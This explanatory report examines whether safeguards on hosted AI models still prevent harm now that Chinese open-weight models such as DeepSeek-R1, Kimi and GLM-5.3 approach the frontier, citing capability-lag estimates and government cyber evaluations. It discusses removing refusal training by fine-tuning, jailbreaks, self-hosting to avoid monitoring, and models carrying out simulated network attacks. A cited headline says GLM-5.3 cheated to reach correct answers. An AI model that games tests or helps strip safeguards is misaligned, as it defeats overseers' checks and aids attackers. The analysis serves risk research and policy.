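# DeepSeek-R1, later Chinese open-weight models, and whether safeguards on hosted AI models still matter

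## What is the argument that open models make safeguards on hosted models pointless?

The substitution argument is that safeguards on commercial AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude prevent little harm, because anyone those services refuse can download a comparable model and run it without safeguards. Parts of it appeared in the American debate over open models in 2024. It became a practical matter in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model close to the best American ones, and other Chinese developers followed with their own.

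### Hosted models, open weights and their safeguards

A language model computes its answers from its weights, the billions of numbers its developer adjusts during training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers. Users send requests through a web page or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and get back only the answers. A model available only in this way is called a hosted model.

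The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Many people call such models "open source", though that term strictly requires a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share the model, and some would also require the training data and code. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research on general-purpose AI for policymakers, illustrated how easy weights are to copy by noting that those of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models of 2024, fit on a USB stick. A developer that hosts a model can still release the weights later, but a release can't be undone because nobody can recall the copies.

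Developers guard against misuse partly through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can train it away. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that this takes only modest fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. A user who cannot change the weights can still try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks work on both hosted and open-weight models.

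Around a hosted model the company can add system-level safeguards: filters that check prompts and answers, logs in which staff look for patterns of abuse, and account bans. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) adds a last resort, since the provider of a closed model can withdraw it altogether. None of this travels with a downloaded file. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list what a developer gives up on release: checks on users' identity, restrictions on what goes into and comes out of the API, and oversight of where and how the model runs. Safety training is then the only mitigation that continues to apply. The admission carries some weight, because one of the two organisations behind that framework is Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. (The other is Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance.)

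### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An open-weight model does the harmful task about as well as the hosted model.
2. The open-weight model's safeguards are weak, or its users can remove them.
3. Misusers can switch to the open-weight model at small cost.
4. Misusers who meet a block on the hosted model do in fact switch.

Therefore, blocking them on the hosted model prevents little harm.

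The substitution argument would apply even if hosted safeguards never failed, to jailbreaks or anything else, because the people they stopped would use an open model instead. But all four premises must be true of the same task, the same people and the same time. For example, an open model may write phishing emails as well as any hosted model and still be useless for breaking into a well-defended network.

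Timing matters because of the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. During that lag, a refusal on the hosted model withholds help that no open-weight model can provide. Misusers may also combine the two kinds of model instead of switching from one to the other. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* assumes that bad actors have both a weaker open model without guardrails and a stronger hosted model with them. They could do the easy work on the open model and take only the hard part to the hosted one, where a refusal would deny them help that the open model can't give.

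Switching takes much more effort for some people than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove, but expects that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to do it. Its concern is with highly motivated actors. Tse and colleagues sort misusers into four tiers: ordinary users with off-the-shelf bypass tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's own. They think the interaction between tiers matters most, because once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can download it.

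Everyone who runs an open-weight model, not just the first person, needs the computing power and expertise to do so. These requirements are substantial for the largest models, which is why Tse and colleagues think the risk from frontier open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The premise that misusers can switch cheaply to an open model looks safe for small models but is doubtful for the largest, unless somebody else runs the model for them.

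The argument also assumes that people blocked by a hosted model will switch to an open one, but they might instead give up or try another jailbreak. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open release, allows that even an open-weight model's default safeguards may deter some opportunistic users, although sophisticated users can remove them. It treats these safeguards as worth having if the misuse they deter outweighs the friction they cause for defenders. The paper also holds that benchmark capability and speed of substitution need to be measured separately, so an open model's high test score is not evidence of how quickly people will switch to it.

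### The marginal-risk debate before 2025

The argument comes from the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, cites a policy brief in which Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others urged judging open models relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this advice into a six-step procedure. An analyst identifies the threat and who is behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk open models add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

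Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models let non-experts produce pictures of specific people and many of these models run on a phone or a laptop. For this kind of harm, they also made a point close to the substitution argument, that people would go on misusing the models already released even if future models had robust safeguards.

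In March 2024 Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan went further in the essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things, as Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) reported. But they argued from a different reason. A model receives a request without its context, so it cannot distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones, and it will allow some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. They wanted defences at the places where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Someone could accept this argument and still think hosted refusals worthwhile, and rejecting it would not rule out the view that open models make them futile.

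A few months later, in July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, adopted the same measure, marginal risk, in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. NTIA counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it exceeded the risks from comparable closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation. The last comparison is the one relevant to substitution, because it makes every past release part of the baseline for the next. NTIA concluded that the evidence could not settle whether restrictions on open weights were warranted. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure, but noted that most research did not yet evaluate it for open models.

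The substitution argument reverses this measure. Instead of asking how much harm an open release adds when hosted models already exist, it considers how much harm a hosted safeguard removes when open models already exist. Each question is reasonable alone, but together they can justify a steady decline in safety: the open release adds little harm because hosted models already let some misuse through, and the hosted safeguard removes little because open models are already available. NTIA warned against the first half of this reasoning, noting that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The *International AI Safety Report* called the cumulative version a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small additions add up to a large risk that nobody ever approved, and proposed setting a tolerable level of risk beforehand. These warnings concern what a company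 or government should do, and do not settle the factual question of whether blocked misusers actually lose anything.

In 2024 the natural reply to that question was that open models were too far behind. TIME reported that November that the research organisation Epoch AI put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones, and that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, then widened the gap. Epoch AI found that o1 scored 20 percentage points higher than Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 29 points higher on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark.

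Epoch's researchers said a lag of that size gave companies and governments time to study a new ability before it appeared in open models. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos told TIME that a widening gap would let frontier safety work focus on closed models, while a narrowing one would require answering the harder question of how to regulate open development, which has no central party to regulate. NTIA had already recommended that the government track the lag. Later estimates are far shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

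### Three routes to a Chinese model

"Using DeepSeek" can mean three things, which differ in who can stop a misuser. One is using the developer's own hosted service, where DeepSeek can filter, log and ban just as OpenAI can, even though the weights are also public. Some models are available this way before their weights are released. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access and offered it through an API, and published the full weights only after further safety evaluations. Until then, anyone misusing the model through the API was using a hosted model whose full weights were not public.

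Customers can also pay another company, such as Together or Amazon (through its Bedrock service), to run open-weight models for them. The original developer does not see this use by default, but the host knows which models it is running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could coordinate with hosts on monitoring. Traffic of this general kind is large. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, showing that open models accounted for about a third of all tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure use) by late 2025.

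Self-hosting means running the downloaded weights on hardware that the user owns or rents. No company runs the model for the user, so no one can filter prompts or ban accounts. A cloud firm that rents out the hardware is a partial exception because, although it does not operate the model, it can receive a legal demand. NTIA pointed out that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, where such demands have some effect.

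An attacker can avoid every host's safeguards only by running the model themselves. If Anthropic bans an attacker who then opens an account on DeepSeek's website, the attacker has moved to a hosted service with looser safeguards, which DeepSeek could tighten the next day. That move doesn't show that open weights mattered. If the attacker instead goes to a third company that serves the same model, open weights did help by increasing the number of possible hosts, but each host can still refuse. Reports that an attacker "used DeepSeek" are therefore weak evidence for the substitution argument until it is known whether the attacker used DeepSeek's website, another host or a self-hosted copy.

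### What should be true if the argument is right

If the argument is sound, open models should be only slightly behind hosted ones on harmful tasks, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. A large and lasting gap on those tasks would count heavily against it. Similar scores on general tests are not enough to support the argument, and the size of the gap on general tests depends on which ones are used. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* found open models roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

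If the argument is right, open-weight models should also comply readily with harmful requests. Testers measure this by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. The rate should be high either for the model as released or after cheap modification. Refusals that survived determined fine-tuning would weaken the argument. A high rate supports the argument only alongside evidence that the model can give useful answers.

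If the argument is right, there should be signs of misusers moving to open models after hosted services block them. Growth in misuse of open models is not enough to show this, since misuse may be growing everywhere. A lack of observed moves is only weak evidence against the argument, because self-hosting leaves no log with any developer. Stronger evidence would be attackers who keep struggling with jailbreaks and bans on hosted models even though they could download an open model for free. Their persistence would suggest that open models are worse or harder to use than the argument assumes.

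Finally, refusals should prevent little harm. This claim is about a safeguard's marginal value, meaning the harm it prevents after accounting for what blocked misusers do instead. A benchmark can't measure that directly, because it depends on how many misusers give up, how many switch to a substitute, and how much worse the substitute works for them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

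## What did DeepSeek-R1 and its successors make freely available?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on a machine-learning test, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, released four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, which lets it check and correct its work. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach a correct result.

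*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, or weights. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that only part of the network, here 37 billion parameters, processes each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number active determines how much computing each token takes.

The paper also explained how to make such a model. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model it already had, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of 16 answers to each problem. Training then made the better answers more likely, weighting each by (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation. This alone raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Further rounds of training made the output readable and improved its writing.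 Guo and colleagues estimated that all this cost $294,000 in rented computing, not counting the base model.

DeepSeek also published six smaller models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek trained existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples. People who couldn't run R1 itself could still run a model that had learned from it.

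### R1 against o1

R1 was level with the December 2024 version of o1 on mathematics and competitive programming. Guo and colleagues report 79.8% for R1 against 79.2% for o1 on AIME, and ratings of 2,029 against 2,061 on the programming site Codeforces. R1 was further behind on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science (71.5% against 75.7%), on the code-editing test Aider (53.3% against 61.7%) and on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts (30.1% against 47.0%). The o1 figures came from OpenAI's own reports, because DeepSeek had trouble reaching OpenAI's API from mainland China, so the two models were not tested together under the same conditions.

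The paper acknowledges that R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and that it had improved little on V3 at software engineering. Later results from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, support the second point. CAISI measured 72.6% for R1 on the GPQA science questions, close to DeepSeek's own figure. But on SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model must fix real faults in published software, it measured 25.4%, compared with the 49.2% DeepSeek had reported. Part of that difference comes from the set-up, since CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'. Still, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 63.0% in the same CAISI comparison. R1 was close to the frontier at solving self-contained problems and much weaker at practical work that takes many steps.

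### The releases after R1

Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. This was a change from 2024, when, as *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes, Alibaba restricted some of its models to research. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* compared the release to R1's. A reasoning version, K2 Thinking, followed in November (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*).

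Moonshot added a clause to the MIT licence for these models, requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Models also got larger. According to Shepparton News, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was one of the two largest in China until Kimi K3 arrived with 2.8 trillion. Between those two releases, in June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI evaluated in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

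| Weights released | Model | Parameters (active) | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT | Guo and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B, updated reasoning version | 235 billion (22 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Epoch AI; Meinhardt and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Modified MIT | The Decoder; Willison |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Modified MIT | The Decoder |
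| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Unconfirmed | Shepparton News |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Unconfirmed | Willison |
| By November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Z.ai, its developer |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Moonshot's own, with commercial conditions | Metro Libre |

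The last release was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that Moonshot offered the model through its apps and API in late October and said it would publish the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot published them that day on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next day. K3.1 Pro was available only as a hosted model for about twelve days.

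The licence for Moonshot's model allows use, modification and redistribution, but according to Metro Libre it now requires a company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. This gives Moonshot some control over the large hosts that run its model for others. It doesn't stop someone who ignores the licence from running a private copy, though few people own machines that can hold a model of this size.

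Freely available models also differ in how much they are used. CAISI found that a month after its release, K2 Thinking had been downloaded from Hugging Face only a tenth as many times as R1 had at the same age.

### Measuring the lag in months

Estimates of the capability lag start from a single score for each model. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks on one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The lag is the time between the first date a closed model had reached at least the open model's score and the open model's release.

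Epoch AI equated its earlier average lag of three months with 7 points on the index, similar to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. Its average lag since January 2026 is four months, which corresponds to 8 points, similar to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In both periods, open models were about one notable OpenAI release behind.

Open models advance unevenly, which averages don't show. In Epoch AI's table, the July 2025 version of Qwen3 scores 145.8 and K2 Thinking, from November, scores 145.6, so open models had barely moved on this scale in over three months. Closed models meanwhile went from 150.0 (GPT-5, August) to 153.5 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November). Then in April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6, between those two closed models. GPT-5 was eight months older than K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro was five months older, so the lag depends on which one the analyst counts as matched. The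 confidence interval for K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes both scores.

CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model succeeds is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates all abilities and difficulties together, from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the strongest open-weight model at the time. CAISI placed it level on this scale with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

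GLM-5.2 looks much closer to closed models on the combined score of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Using that score, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older. The results probably differ because the tests did. Artificial Analysis used well-known benchmarks such as GPQA, while CAISI's mix included private ones it had written itself.

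Neither number applies to every skill. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind.

### Public tests flatter open models

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 depend heavily on the choice of test. GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified are public, so developers can train on the questions or on close imitations of them. In PortBench, which is not public, a model has to translate a command-line program from one programming language to another, and CAISI checks the new version against hidden tests.

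| Score (%) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

All the figures come from CAISI. GLM-5.2 matches Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on the science questions, but on PortBench it scores 19 points below Opus and 36 below GPT-5.5. These gaps are far larger than the margins of error. A faulty installation probably doesn't explain them, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on servers it rented and reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks.

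Training on public tests may not account for the whole difference. GPQA Diamond has become too easy to separate the best models, which all score above 90%. It also consists of multiple-choice questions, whereas PortBench requires a long programming task. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified, even though that test is also public. So some of the PortBench gap probably reflects a real weakness at long tasks, which exam questions don't measure.

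The strongest evidence that public results overstate GLM-5.2's ability comes from programming, where the tasks being compared are roughly similar. Z.ai cited standard coding benchmarks to place the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on software engineering tasks that no developer could have trained on. There was a similar discrepancy for K2 Thinking, which scored 71.3% on SWE-Bench Verified according to Moonshot but 56.2% when CAISI tested it, below GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

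In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark calls Kimi K3's scores exceptionally strong but sees a brittleness that suggests it, too, was tuned to the benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, so his impression deserves less weight than a measurement. But Artificial Analysis evidently thought the problem worth fixing. In November 2026 it rebuilt its index so that developers could not train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

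IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's own figures for K3.1 Pro, which are uneven in the same way. K3.1 Pro scores 94.2% on GPQA Diamond, against 93.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 96.1% for GPT-6 Astra, two of the leading hosted models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it beats Astra by 65.7% to 58.2%. But it scores 31.5% on Program Bench, against 65.0% for Opus 5.5, and 38.1% on a scientific version of Terminal-Bench, against 68.1% for Astra.

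Rankings based on records of real use are harder to train for. Agent Arena ranks models using signs of success and frustration in users' own sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, over more than 17,500 sessions.

### What "near-frontier" can and cannot mean

On these figures, "near-frontier" means that an open model performs about as well, averaged over many tasks, as the best closed models did three to six months earlier. There may be no measurable difference between such a model and the current leaders on exam-style science questions, but the gap can be large on long programming tasks. GLM-5.2, for example, scored little more than half of what GPT-5.5 did on PortBench.

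For the substitution argument, the lag between open and closed models matters less than whether an open model is good enough for the task. By June 2026, someone whose task needed only the abilities of GPT-5.2 could download a model of about that strength, however far closed models had advanced since. General scores cannot show which harmful tasks such a model can do. The lag also varies by subject in CAISI's report. On hacking, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older, compared with six months overall.

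## How far behind are open models at hacking?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023, but it first published an estimate of the lag between open and closed models in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The institute's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

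AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open model at hacking when it came out. It tested them on small, self-contained problems and on carrying out a complete attack on a simulated company network. The models were less far behind on the small problems than on the network attack.

### AISI's short tasks and its simulated network

The small problems were 70 tasks in areas such as attacking websites, working out what a compiled program does, and cryptography. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require an expert with more than ten years. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

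GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the closed models at all four difficulty levels, so it had no large weakness on hard tasks. There were only eight expert tasks, which is too few to detect a small weakness.

To test complete attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate vulnerabilities. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four zones. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

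GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model at hacking. On this test, V4-Pro was at least seven months behind, so AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better.

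AISI has only a few ranges, so it gives this result less weight than the results from the 70 tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference matters to an attacker because a skilled person could do the planning and leave the individual steps to the model, but only if the model can do them.

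AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned against using the current lag to predict future ones. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched were all older than these two.

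This is why open models could be only four months behind and still be much less capable. CAISI agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. But in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on a web browser, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. On a set of difficult security puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%. AISI found a similar difference on its simulated network. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the newest closed models tested there, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, nearly completed the whole attack.

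The open models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 $6.12. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI based these costs on developers' advertised prices for their own hosted services, although it ran the open models elsewhere. Someone who self-hosts a model so that no company can see their hacking pays for hardware instead, so the $0.28 figure doesn't apply to them.

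### Kimi K3 and the safeguards that were switched off

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the results a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. For each vulnerability, the model gets an unpatched copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. It then has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make V8 do something it shouldn't.

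CAISI awards credit for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, through reading and writing its memory, to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The score is the percentage of milestones a model reaches across all tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

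These percentages make K3 look closer to the leading American models than it was, because all of its credit came from the lower milestones. K3 reached the last milestone, arbitrary code execution, on none of the 41 tasks, while those models reached it on an average of 20. An attacker needs arbitrary code execution to take over a computer through the browser, and a crash is of little use to them.

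K3 did better on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, the best in six or seven runs out of ten. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network.

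The institutes ran only some of their usual tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than its general scores imply. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from its models' answers would contain little about writing exploits. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's safeguards limited the hacking ability of a competitor's open model as well as that of Anthropic's own users. But the accusation is unproven, and K3 may instead have the same weakness at long, exacting tasks that CAISI found in GLM-5.2 when it tested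 that model on programming.

The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most that each model could do. The public versions have those safeguards on. Someone trying to misuse these models through an ordinary account would therefore get less help than the scores suggest, and might get less than from K3.

For the substitution argument, the comparison with safeguards off is still the right one. It measures the difference between the help a misuser can get from an open model and the help they could get from a hosted model without safeguards. Hosted safeguards withhold that extra help, as long as the misuser can't jailbreak the model. On ExploitBench in July 2026, the difference was about 20 complete exploits out of 41.

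### GLM-5.3 and the jump of April 2026

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's own ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3, although the two share a base model. Z.ai made this improvement in about two months. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai attributed it to further training on longer and more varied tasks.

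CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the best open-weight model at hacking so far, about four months behind the American frontier. Kumari (2026) notes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that CAISI's frontier included models that only vetted customers can use. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI, using its own index of hacking tests, estimated a lag of six to seven months. A difference of two or three months between such indexes is not surprising.

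Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind the April jump. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated exploits by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models of this kind have now reached the public. Kumari reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance.

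Anthropic also ran 100 tasks of its own in which the model had to take control of a running program. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of them and Mythos on 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed them all. Kumari adds that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had also failed every task. The test separates GLM-5.3 from earlier open models, but a difference of two successes is too small to rank it against Mythos.

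In other experiments, researchers worked alongside the model. In one, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who opened a malicious web page. The model worked for a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's time and eight hours of the model's, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researchers were experts who knew what to ask for, so these experiments don't show what a beginner could do.

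Anthropic sells hosted models and benefits if people see open ones as dangerous. But its main result agrees with CAISI's, since Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. An open model had reproduced the April jump, something AISI could not predict in July. This took about as long as GLM-5.2 had taken to match Opus 4.6.

By then closed models had improved. Z.ai itself reported that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding of near parity between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, which CAISI had measured at 57.2% on the same benchmark. Headlines saying that GLM-5.3 rivals "Mythos" and that it trails far behind can therefore both be correct, if the first means Mythos Preview and the second means Mythos 5.

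### Complete attacks by GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, modelled 13 scenarios on real incidents and tested GLM-5.3 on them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model had to choose a line of attack, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once each. In those three, it used access to one application to reach internal services, opened new connections between parts of the network, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data.

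This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The current leaders were far ahead. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, although that test was not identical.

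A test by Vals, another evaluation company, found a much smaller gap. Wired reported it in early November 2026, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises the results. Vals built a simulated company network that the models could enter through a public website. It also built a harder scenario in which they had to break into one company to reach another. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to vetted partners, achieved 81% of the goals, and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73%.

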